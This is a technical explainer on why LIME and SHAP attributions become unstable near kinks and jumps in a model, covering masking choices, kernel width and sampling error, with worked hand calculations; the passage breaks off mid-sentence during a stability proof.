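# Why LIME and SHAP explanations become unstable when a model is not locally smooth

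## How LIME and SHAP produce feature scores, and what they assume about the model

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For one input, such as a loan application, a scan or a sentence, each method produces an attribution, which is a list of scores meant to show how far each feature pushed the prediction up or down. Both methods make altered copies of the input, known as perturbations, run the model on them and turn the results into scores. They work on any model because they need only its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*,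 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that both methods could give markedly different attributions to two nearly identical inputs, even where the model's prediction had hardly changed.

In a hypothetical example, two people apply to the same bank for a loan. Both have 4,000 dollars in their account, but the first earns 50,000 dollars a year and the second earns 50,400. The bank's model predicts a default risk of 0.9 for both, and the bank refuses them. SHAP gives the first applicant's income a score of 0.50 and her balance 0.20, while the second applicant's income gets 0.15 and his balance 0.55. Based on these scores, the bank tells the first applicant that she earns too little and the second that he has saved too little, even though the 400-dollar difference in their incomes did not affect the decision.

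The applicants are invented, but their scores follow from a small model described below. Their incomes differ by 0.8 percent, and *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) points out that rounding can put a reported income out by a few percent. The same person could therefore receive either reason, depending on how somebody filled in the form. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse case, in which one applicant is told to raise her salary and another with a very similar profile is told to lower his. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that a doctor who sees one patient's SHAP score for age will naturally assume that similar patients have similar scores, and cannot tell from the score when that assumption is false.

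### How LIME computes its scores

A complicated curve often looks straight when magnified. LIME relies on this when it approximates the model near one input with a straight line, or with a plane when there are several features. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) break the procedure into four steps in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*.

1. LIME draws a number of perturbations of the input x. In a text it deletes random words, in an image it greys out random patches, and in a table it changes the numbers (the default software first sorts each number into a bin).
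2. It runs the model f on every perturbation z and records the output f(z).
3. It gives each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance from x.
4. It fits a simple model g, the surrogate, to the weighted results. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients are the attribution.

The fit in the last step is a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

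Here z′ is the perturbation in the form the surrogate takes as input, for instance a row of ones and zeros for words kept and deleted. The squared term is the surrogate's error on one perturbation, and π is that perturbation's weight. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and his co-authors use it to cap the number of features in the explanation. A preliminary regression picks the K most useful features, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.

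D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls. With σ = 1, a perturbation at distance 0.5 from the input has a weight of 0.78, one at distance 1 has 0.37, and one at distance 2 has 0.02. Doubling σ raises that last weight to 0.37. The kernel width therefore largely determines what "local" means, and there is no theorem for choosing its value. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choices here heuristic, which seems fair.

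### How SHAP computes its scores

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to score features. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. People join the team one at a time, and each person's share is how much the proceeds rise when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. SHAP applies this rule with features in place of people and the model's prediction in place of the proceeds.

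The calculation needs a number for every incomplete team. The value function v(S) provides it. It is the model's average output when the features in the subset S keep the values they have in the input and the user masks the others, which means replacing their values so that they carry no information about this particular case. With F for the full set of d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

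$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when feature i is added to the subset S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The bank's model makes a good test, since it has only two features. It is a small decision tree:

| Balance | Income | Predicted risk |
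|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars or more | below 50,200 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 dollars or more | 50,200 or more | 0.2 |
| below 10,000 dollars | below 55,000 | 0.9 |
| below 10,000 dollars | 55,000 or more | 0.6 |

Suppose the bank masks a feature by putting in the value of a reference customer who earns 60,000 dollars and has 20,000 in the account. For the first applicant, masking both features leaves the reference customer, so v(∅) = 0.2. Keeping only her income gives a customer with 50,000 in income and 20,000 in the account, whose risk is 0.9. Keeping only her balance gives 60,000 and 4,000, with a risk of 0.6. Keeping both gives the applicant herself, at 0.9. Two features can arrive in two orders, each with weight one half:

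- income: ½ [(0.9 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.50
- balance: ½ [(0.6 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.9)] = 0.20

The scores add up to 0.70, the difference between the reference customer's 0.2 and the applicant's 0.9. Their sum always equals this difference. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and show that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other requirements: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature counts for more.

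That uniqueness applies to the formula but doesn't determine how to mask features. Most models need a value in every field, so the user has to replace each masked feature with something. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) describe each of the three usual conventions as averaging the model's output over some distribution of replacement values.

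| Masking | Value function v(S) | What replaces the applicant's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f with the features outside S set to fixed values | The reference customer's 20,000 dollars |
| Marginal | Average of f with the features outside S drawn from background data | The balance of each customer in the background data in turn, whatever that customer earns |
| Conditional | Average of f over cases that match the input on S | The balances of customers who earn what she earns |

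SHAP draws its replacement values from reference examples called background data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that marginal and conditional masking agree only when the features are independent. Incomes and balances are not independent, so one applicant can have two correct sets of SHAP scores. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional masking, but because this is hard to estimate, they approximated it with marginal masking by treating the features as independent. Marginal masking is also the common choice in practice and is implemented in the Python package `shap`. Many critics fault it because it can produce combinations of values that no real customer has.

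Cost is the remaining obstacle. A model with 30 features has more than a billion subsets, and every one needs its own v(S). Lundberg and Lee's answer, KernelSHAP, recasts the calculation as a regression. Each subset becomes a row of ones and zeros, one for a kept feature and zero for a masked feature, and v(S) is the number to predict. They prove that a linear fit over all the rows returns the Shapley values if a subset with s kept features has the weight

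$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty subset and the full one, so in practice the intercept must equal v(∅) and the scores must add up to f(x) − v(∅). When there are too many subsets to list, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee present this method as a version of LIME with the right weights. The important difference here is that its weights don't depend on how close an altered copy is to the input. With four features, a subset that keeps one feature has weight 0.25, a subset that keeps two has 0.125, and a subset that keeps three has 0.25. A copy that keeps only one original feature therefore counts as much as a copy that changes only one.

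### Lines, kinks and steps

How much either method's scores move when the input moves depends on the shape of the function f. Three properties describe that shape.

A function is continuous at a point if keeping the input close enough to that point keeps the output as close as desired to its value there. It is differentiable at the point if it also has one definite slope there, so that a straight line matches it more and more closely as one zooms in. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, defined formally as the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs.

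The line f(x) = 3x is continuous and differentiable everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is 3. The function f(x) = |x| is also continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from −1 to 1. A step function that equals 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards has an infinite Lipschitz constant. Inputs of −0.001 and 0.001 lie 0.002 apart and their outputs differ by 1, a ratio of 500, and this ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach zero from either side.

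The same inequality applies to explanations if the list of scores replaces f. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses it to define a robust explanation method. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer a local form that compares an input only with its neighbours, because nobody expects distant inputs to share an explanation.

Common models differ in how smooth they are. Linear and logistic regression are smooth. A decision tree cuts the input space into boxes and returns one constant per box, so its slope is zero inside a box and its output jumps at the borders. Random forests average many trees and gradient-boosted trees add them, which makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the output remains piecewise constant however many trees there are. In a forest that averages 100 trees, each with an output between 0 and 1, crossing one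 tree's threshold moves the prediction by at most 0.01, but several trees may well have thresholds close together.

Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, are continuous and made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Lin and colleagues assume a finite Lipschitz constant and call the assumption mild, because most deep networks are chains of layers that each have one. But a finite constant can still be large. The usual upper bound multiplies the constants of successive layers, so five layers with a constant of 4 each give a bound of 1,024. A function that steep could rise from 0 to 1 over about a thousandth of a unit of input, which would look like a sudden jump to anyone comparing two loan applicants.

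The choice of output also affects whether the explained function is smooth. Ribeiro and colleagues allow f to be either a probability or a yes-or-no label. The label is a step function, even if the underlying probability is smooth.

### What each method needs from the model

LIME needs the model to be nearly linear across its sampling window, the region where perturbations fall and still carry appreciable weight. Smoothness at the single point x is not enough, because the window has width. If the model is exactly linear throughout the window and the surrogate can use every feature without a penalty, weighted least squares recovers the same linear function from any adequate sample, at any kernel width, for every input whose window lies inside the linear region. If the model bends inside the window, LIME still returns a linear function, but which one depends on where the perturbations landed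 and how much weight each received.

Widening the sampling window can make scores steadier but less faithful, meaning that they describe the model's behaviour less accurately. The function f(x) = |x|, which has a kink at 0, provides a simple example. At x = 0.1, a line fitted to two equally weighted perturbations at 0.05 and 0.15 has a slope of 1. If the perturbations are at −0.2 and 0.4 instead, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.4 and the slope drops to 0.33. At x = −0.1, the same two windows give slopes of −1 and −0.33. The wider window reduces the difference between the slopes at these two inputs from 2 to 0.67, but the function has no slope of 0.33 anywhere. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, acknowledges that a model which is highly non-linear even near the input may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggests reporting the surrogate's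 fit alongside the scores.

SHAP needs the model f to be continuous at the masked inputs, the mixtures of kept and replaced values on which it runs the model. It doesn't need f to be locally linear, because it doesn't fit a local line. If f is continuous at every masked input, a small enough change in the original input changes each v(S) only slightly. The scores are weighted sums of these values, so they change only slightly too. But a masked input may be far from the input that the user wants explained.

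The two applicants get different SHAP scores even though the model is flat around both of them, with a risk of 0.9 for anyone with under 10,000 dollars in the account and an income below 55,000. Their incomes fall on either side of a step at 50,200, but that step applies to customers with larger balances than either applicant has. SHAP reaches the step when it masks the balance, replacing it with the larger reference balance. With that balance, the first applicant's income of 50,000 gives a risk of 0.9, and the second's income of 50,400 gives 0.2. Only this one of the four values differs between the applicants, but it changes the income score from 0.50 to ½ [(0.2 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.6)] = 0.15 and the balance score from 0.20 to 0.55. LIME with a window narrow enough to stay inside the flat region would give both applicants the same scores, all zeros, which would not help either of them.

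Averaging over background data reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the bank uses marginal masking with 100 background customers, 60 of whom have balances of 10,000 dollars or more. The value for "income only" then falls from 0.9 to 0.48 between the two applicants, instead of from 0.9 to 0.2. Only the balances are averaged, while income stays fixed at each applicant's own figure, so a step in the model's output along the income axis still affects the value.

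Lin and colleagues state the requirement using Lipschitz constants. Under baseline or marginal masking, every v(S) has the same constant L as the model. Under conditional masking, the constant becomes L + 2BM, where B bounds the size of the model's output and M limits how fast the distribution of the masked features can shift as the kept ones change. If the features are independent, M = 0 and the constant is again L. With L = 2, B = 1 and M = 3, the constant rises from 2 to 8, so strong correlation in the data can by itself make conditional scores change faster than the model's output. For a tree, L is infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee.

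SHAP's scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so, as Günther and colleagues observe, they can stay steady within a region only if the prediction does. If the prediction jumps by 0.7 between two neighbours, the sums of their scores must also differ by 0.7. A steady prediction does not guarantee steady scores, however, as the example of the two applicants shows.

### Three kinds of instability

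Published complaints that LIME or SHAP is "unstable" refer to at least three different things.

Rerun variance is the difference between explanations when the same method is run again on the same input, with the same model and settings. It comes only from random sampling. *DLIME* (2019) reports that two runs of LIME on one instance can select different features and give them different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant perturbations little weight. KernelSHAP also has rerun variance when it samples subsets. The bank's calculation has none because it evaluates all four subsets with a fixed reference customer.

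Input sensitivity is the difference that remains between the explanations of two nearby inputs after sampling noise is removed. The difference between the applicants' scores, 0.50 and 0.15, is entirely input sensitivity, so no amount of extra computing would reduce it.

Setting sensitivity comes from the user's choices, such as the kernel width, the bins or the background data. If the bank's reference customer had 8,000 dollars in the account instead of 20,000, both applicants would score 0.30 for income and 0 for balance. Their scores would no longer differ, even though neither the model nor the applicants had changed.

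Papers often don't separate these kinds of instability. *ABLE* (2025) defines stability as robustness to minor noise in the input or to a new sampling seed. Dhurandhar and colleagues likewise measure variation across "the same or close by examples". *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) does separate input changes from the choice of settings, and also considers changes to the model. But it calls LIME unstable by design because every call draws new perturbations, which is rerun variance. The kinds also interact, since the choice of settings can affect how large the rerun variance is. In a test on a credit-risk model in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), one customer's explanations were consistent across calls under one kernel width and regression penalty, but differed at every call under another.

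Sampling noise can distort measurements of how sensitive explanations are to small changes in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimate this sensitivity by searching near an input for the neighbour with the largest ratio of change in scores to change in input. If sampling noise alone shifts LIME's scores by 0.02 between runs, two inputs 0.01 apart will show a ratio of 2 even when their noise-free explanations are identical, and the search will tend to pick out such pairs. They describe no step that removes this noise, so their LIME figures probably reflect both noise and real differences between explanations. Quadrupling the number of perturbations would roughly halve the noise without changing the real differences.

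## What the two methods report near a jump: a worked example

In an early demonstration, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran LIME and SHAP on two classifiers trained on the same two-dimensional data. The scores for a linear classifier were stable, while those for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. A model with a single jump is simple enough that we can work out its exact scores by hand, which we can't do for a neural network.

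### LIME and a single step

Our example model has one feature, x, and outputs 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. To explain its output at x, we draw perturbed inputs a from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation s, run the model on each, and fit a straight line by ordinary least squares. The slope of that line is the feature's score, and s is the width of the sampling window.

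This is a simplified form of LIME, which *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* calls C-LIME, for Continuous LIME. It has no penalty term, and it weights every perturbation equally, since the normal distribution already puts most of them close to x. It also skips LIME's binning step, to isolate the effect of the model. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, LIME by default uses four bins divided at the quartiles. With bins, the large-sample scores depend on the input only through the bins it falls in, so they are constant inside a bin and can jump at its edge regardless of the model.

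With enough perturbations, the least-squares slope settles at the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a. Write each perturbation as a = x + sz, where z is a standard normal variable with density q(z) = exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). The model outputs 1 exactly when z is greater than −x/s, so

$$\beta(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-x)f(a)]}{s^2}=\frac{1}{s}\int_{-x/s}^{\infty}z\,q(z)\,dz=\frac{1}{s}\,q\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right)$$

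The last step works because z q(z) is the derivative of −q(z).

With s = 0.1, the score is 3.99 at the jump and falls equally on both sides, to 2.42 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.044 at a distance of 0.3. The model predicts 1 for inputs at both 0.05 and 0.15, but their scores are 3.52 and 1.30. These figures contain no sampling noise, so the whole difference is input sensitivity.

### Narrow windows are more local and less stable

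The derivative of the score with respect to x is −(x/s³) q(x/s). Its magnitude is largest at x = ±s, one window width from the jump, where it equals 0.242/s². With s = 0.1 that is 24.2, so moving the input by 0.01 there changes the score by about 0.24.

| Window width s | Score at the jump | Distance at which the score falls to 1% of that | Fastest change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.98 | 0.15 | 96.8 |
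| 0.1 | 3.99 | 0.30 | 24.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.99 | 0.61 | 6.05 |

Halving the window halves the range of inputs whose scores the jump makes unstable, but scores within that range change four times as fast.

There is also no obviously correct width. At a distance of 0.3 from the jump, the score is practically zero with s = 0.05, 0.044 with s = 0.1, 0.81 with s = 0.3 and 0.38 with s = 1. It is highest when s equals the distance to the jump. Dhurandhar and colleagues show the same pattern in a synthetic model with one class sandwiched between two regions of another. LIME's scores differ significantly between kernel widths of 1 and 2 near the class boundaries, but they agree at a point well inside a class. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data.

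On a random forest, a small enough window gives every feature a score of zero. *s-LIME* (2022) calls such scores mathematically consistent but useless, because their information is too local. It suggests either a wider window or a rule-based explanation.

*OptiLIME* (2020) gives the usual argument for using a narrow window despite some instability. On a differentiable function, a narrower window should improve the surrogate's fit, measured by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the line accounts for. As expected, R² fell as the kernel width grew in repeated runs of LIME on a toy dataset. The scores also became more consistent from run to run, though both trends were noisy.

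But the argument depends on the function being differentiable. A step has the same shape at every scale, so for an input exactly at the jump, R² is 2/π, about 0.64, whatever the window's width. A narrower window therefore makes the scores less stable without improving the fit. R² can also be misleading farther from the jump. At a distance of 0.3 with s = 0.1, it is only 0.015, although the line is almost exactly right for 99.9 percent of the perturbations.

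### Sampling error at jumps, kinks and curves

So far the number of perturbations has been unlimited. With a finite number n, the slope differs from run to run, even though the model always gives the same output for the same input. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) explain in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that if the true relationship is not a straight line and the inputs are random, the fitted slope varies from sample to sample even when the outputs contain no error. On a step, the slope depends on which points the sample includes, whereas any two points on a straight line give the same slope.

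Statisticians calculate the size of this variation with the sandwich estimator, which *maars* (2021) implements for the programming language R. Let r(a) be the gap between the model's output at a and the best-fitting line. With one feature, the standard error of the slope is then approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{s^2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-x)^2\,r(a)^2\bigr]}$$

The distance a − x is typically about s, so the standard error is roughly the typical gap divided by s√n. How it depends on s therefore depends on how the gap shrinks as the window narrows. At a jump the gap doesn't shrink at all, because the output still goes from 0 to 1 however narrow the window is. At a kink the gap is proportional to s. For a twice-differentiable function it is proportional to s², since only curvature separates the function from its tangent. Dividing by s√n gives three rates:

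| Shape inside the window | Example, at x = 0 | Standard error | n = 1,000, s = 0.1 | n = 1,000, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | The step model | 0.30/(s√n) | 0.095 | 0.191 |
| Kink | The absolute value of x | 1.04/√n | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Smooth curve | x² | 3.16 s/√n | 0.010 | 0.005 |

For the step model, the expectation under the root is s²(1/4 − 1/(2π)), or 0.0908s², and its square root gives the 0.30.

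A narrower window therefore reduces the noise when the model is smooth, makes no difference at a kink and increases the noise at a jump. Roughness in the model makes explanations vary more between reruns, as well as making them more sensitive to changes in the input.

The error of 0.095 is only 2.4 percent of the score of 3.99, and because both figures grow as 1/s, that percentage is the same for every width. The relative error is much larger for inputs a little further from the jump. At a distance of 0.3, the standard error is 0.038 and the score is only 0.044. On average, 1.35 of the 1,000 perturbations fall on the far side of the jump. In about 26 percent of runs none do, and the score is exactly zero. One crossing gives a score of about 0.033 and two give about 0.066. Someone who reran the explanation a few times would see the feature switch between irrelevant and relevant. Reducing the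 error to a tenth of the score would take about 72,000 perturbations.

The noise also affects the scores of features that the model ignores. Suppose the input has a second feature with no effect on the output, and LIME perturbs it independently with the same width. The second feature's large-sample score is zero, but at the jump its standard error is also 0.095.

These rates may explain a mismatch between theory and experiment in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. One of its theorems gives a number of perturbations that is enough for C-LIME to come close to its large-sample score, and that number grows steeply as s shrinks. But in the paper's experiments on a neural network that predicts company bankruptcies, with variances s² of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the scores stabilized with fewer perturbations when the variance was smaller. The paper suggests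 that its worst-case analysis was too pessimistic. However, the theorem covers every function with outputs between −1 and 1, including steps, while the network used a smooth activation function, for which the error should fall as s does. The same experiment on a random forest would probably have matched the theorem more closely.

Standard LIME also has trouble with narrow windows because most of its perturbations land too far from the input to get much weight. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) calculates the weights for an image divided into 20 patches at the default kernel width of 0.25. A perturbation with one patch missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with half the patches missing has about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one perturbation in 50,000 has fewer than two patches missing. A narrow kernel therefore reduces the number of perturbations that effectively count, in addition to any increase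 in error from the jump itself.

### The score as an averaged gradient

The formula for the step model has another interpretation. Let F(x) be the model's average output over a window centred on x. For the step model this is the probability that a perturbation is positive, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x crosses the jump. The slope of F at x is (1/s) q(x/s), exactly the LIME score. This is no coincidence. For any bounded model f, differentiating the normal density inside the average gives

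$$F'(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-x)f(a)]}{s^2}$$

which is the least-squares slope again. C-LIME's noise-free score is therefore the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model.

If f is continuous and its slopes are bounded, averaging and differentiating give the same result in either order, so the score is also the model's gradient averaged over the window. For example, for f(x) = |x| at x = 0.1 with s = 0.1, about 84 percent of the perturbations fall where the slope is 1 and 16 percent where it is −1, so the score is about 0.68.

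Averaging gradients like this is an explanation method in its own right. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced it for image classifiers, on the grounds that a network's gradient can fluctuate sharply over changes too small for a person to see. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected output when they draw from the same normal distribution. With several features and covariance matrix Σ, that output is

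$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\bigl(a,f(a)\bigr)$$

In experiments on three datasets, the two methods' scores were close with as few as 100 perturbations. The paper also derives a limit of G/(2s) on how fast the scores can change if the model's gradient never exceeds G. This limit appears to be too small by a factor of two. For the absolute value of x, G = 1, so the limit is 0.5/s, but the score changes at a rate of 0.80/s at the kink. The dependence on 1/s is right, and is milder than the 1/s² dependence at a jump.

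The equivalence theorem is stated for any function, but it fails at a jump. Its proof uses a version of Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal variables, that requires the function to have a derivative only "almost everywhere". The step model meets this condition because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, and a random perturbation has zero probability of landing exactly there. SmoothGrad therefore averages only zeros and returns 0, while C-LIME returns 3.99. But the lemma also requires the function to be continuous (strictly, absolutely continuous, which is a slightly stronger condition), so the equivalence does not hold for decision trees and forests.

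Researchers who train robot controllers know this failure well, because their simulators contain collisions. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses the same step function to show that averaged gradients are biased at a discontinuity, while an estimate from outputs alone is not. The sampled gradients are all identical, so their variance is zero and the bias can't be detected from the sample.

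Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the theorem apply again but doesn't help much in practice. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.0001, so the ramp's slope is 10,000. With s = 0.1 and 1,000 perturbations around the middle of the ramp, an average of 0.4 perturbations land on it. In two thirds of runs, none do and SmoothGrad returns 0. In most of the others, one does and SmoothGrad returns 10. The correct value is still about 3.99, and C-LIME still gets it to within about 0.1. Suh and colleagues call this kind of error empirical bias. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it with a steep sigmoid curve, but also reports that it seemed to matter little in standard robot-control tasks, so how often it would affect explanations of real models is an open question.

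*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps explain why the two methods differ. Both fit a linear function to the model over the same neighbourhood, but C-LIME minimises the squared difference between outputs and SmoothGrad minimises the squared difference between gradients. A flat line matches the step model's gradient everywhere the gradient exists, so it has zero error by SmoothGrad's measure even though it misses the jump.

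### SHAP and a jump somewhere else

C-LIME's score for the step model is highest at the jump and fades with distance, but SHAP scores don't fade in this way. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) use a model that outputs 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. They fix x₂ at 2 and vary x₁. If the background features are independent standard normal variables, SHAP's score for x₁ is 3.75 for every positive x₁ and −3.75 for every other value, so an input just past the jump gets the same score as one far beyond it. In their runs, LIME for tables also gave x₁ a constant score on each side.

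A straight-line fit on a local window did respond to distance, but when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, it gave x₂ a positive score even though x₂ lowers the output there. The window extended across the jump into the region where x₂ raises the output twice as steeply, and the line averaged the two slopes.

In that model the jump is at least where the input is. SHAP's scores can also change abruptly when there is no jump anywhere near the input, as they did for the two loan applicants. That example used a single reference customer, but a simpler model shows that the same thing happens with a full set of background data. The model has two features:

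- If x₁ is zero or negative, it outputs 1.
- If x₁ is positive, it outputs 1 when x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise.

The output is therefore 0 in one quarter of the plane, where x₁ is positive and x₂ is not, and 1 everywhere else. Suppose the two features are independent in the background data and each is positive half the time. The table gives the value function under marginal masking for two inputs 0.02 apart.

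| Features kept | Value at (0.01, 1) | Value at (−0.01, 1) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 3/4 | Three of the four quarters give 1 |
| x₁ only | 1/2 | 1 | A positive x₁ needs a positive x₂, and a negative x₁ needs nothing |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1 | A positive x₂ gives 1 whatever x₁ is |
| Both | 1 | 1 | The prediction itself |

The scores at (0.01, 1) are:

- x₁: ½ [(1/2 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = −1/8
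- x₂: ½ [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1/2)] = 3/8

The scores at (−0.01, 1) are:

- x₁: ½ [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = 1/8
- x₂: ½ [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] = 1/8

Both pairs of scores add up to 1/4, as local accuracy requires. But the score for x₁ changes sign between the two inputs, and the score for x₂ goes from three times the size of x₁'s, with the opposite sign, to equal to it. The pair of scores changes by about 18 times the distance between the inputs. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs move closer together on either side of x₁ = 0, because each input's scores stay the same however small the distance is.

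The model outputs 1 for every positive x₂, so it is constant around both inputs, and the nearest point where it outputs 0 is a full unit away. The jump responsible is at x₁ = 0 when x₂ is negative, and SHAP reaches it when it keeps x₁ and draws x₂ from the background data. Half of those draws are negative, and they change the output to 0 for the first input but leave it at 1 for the second. The scores would be the same if the inputs were (0.01, 100) and (−0.01, 100), a hundred units from the nearest point where the model outputs 0.

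Sampling noise is too small to explain the instability. If SHAP estimates the "x₁ only" value from 100 background rows, the standard error for the first input is 0.05, while the true difference between the inputs is 0.5. Impossible combinations of features don't explain it either. The features are independent, so an input such as (0.01, −1) is as ordinary as any other, and conditional masking would give exactly the same scores.

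The size of the jump does depend on the background data, though. If a share p of its rows have an x₂ of zero or below, crossing x₁ = 0 raises the score for x₁ by p/2 and lowers the score for x₂ by the same amount. This change is 1/4 when p = 1/2, as found above, and 0.01 when p = 0.02. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background rows close to the input. A narrow enough neighbourhood around these two inputs would contain no rows with an x₂ of zero or below, so the abrupt change would disappear. Both scores would also be zero, because all four values would then be 1.

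With ordinary background data, SHAP scores can be unstable even when the model is smooth near the input. If we smoothed this model everywhere within ten units of both inputs, their scores would still differ abruptly as long as some background rows had an x₂ far enough below zero to reach the remaining part of the jump.

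## The view that the model itself causes the instability

SHAP scores are weighted sums of model outputs, and the weights are the same for every input. If two nearby inputs get very different scores under baseline or marginal masking, and sampling noise is not the cause, then the model must have given very different outputs for the two masked inputs for at least one subset of features. On this view, the explanation method only reflects the model's roughness, and the remedy is to train a smoother model. The mathematics is mostly sound, but that roughness accounts for less of the measured instability than one might expect.

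### Measuring how fast explanations change

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the instability with a local version of the Lipschitz constant. For an input x with scores φ(x), they looked for the neighbour x′ that gives the largest value of

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le 0.1}\ \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

They could not find this neighbour with calculus, because LIME and SHAP are procedures rather than differentiable formulas. They used Bayesian optimisation instead, which tries one neighbour at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next. Each trial requires a new explanation, so they allowed 200 trials for the faster methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP.

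For tabular data, they explained random forests trained on standard public datasets, with 100 or 200 test inputs each (the paper gives both numbers). In the Boston house price data, the search found two almost identical inputs with considerably different scores. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, consists of categories, so a change of 0.1 in an input means little. They therefore compared pairs of real cases from a test set of about 600, using a logistic regression as the model. For images, they explained a convolutional neural network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adding a little random noise to a digit barely changed the network's confidence but greatly changed LIME's scores.

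The best support for blaming the model comes from the two-dimensional demonstration in "On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods", where replacing a linear classifier with a neural network made the scores unstable. In the paper's MNIST experiment, however, some methods were much less stable than others even though they were explaining the same model. Across the paper's experiments, methods that use only a model's outputs were more prone to instability than methods that use its gradients. The model can't have caused that difference, although the comparison is rough because each method's scores have their own scale.

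On a random forest, the estimate also depends heavily on how close the input is to a threshold, because the same jump in the scores gives a larger ratio over a shorter distance. Variation between reruns may inflate the LIME figures further, as the paper doesn't mention fixing random seeds. The small search budget tends to lower the estimate, since 40 trials can easily miss the worst neighbour when there are a dozen features. Noise could also contribute to the contrast between the linear classifier and the neural network, because LIME has no sampling noise on an exactly linear model and the linear classifier's scores would therefore look steadier in any case.

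### Why a smooth model gives stable SHAP scores

A proof by Lin and colleagues avoids these measurement problems. They assume that the model f has a finite Lipschitz constant L over the whole input space and compare the exact SHAP scores of two inputs x and x′. Under baseline or marginal masking, the argument has three steps.

1. Masking cannot make the model steeper. For any subset S, both inputs receive the same replacement values r for the masked features, so the two masked copies differ only in the features that SHAP keeps. Averaging over r gives

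$$|v_x(S)-v_{x'}(S)|\le \mathbb{E}_r\,|f(x_S,r)-f(x'_S,r)|\le L\,\|x_S-x'_S\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

2. Each feature's score is a weighted average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), with weights that add up to 1. Both terms of such a difference can move by at most L‖x − x′‖, possibly in opposite directions. The difference, and therefore the average, can move by at most twice that amount.

3. There are d scores. If each moves by at most 2L‖x − x′‖, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most √d times as large.

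The result is

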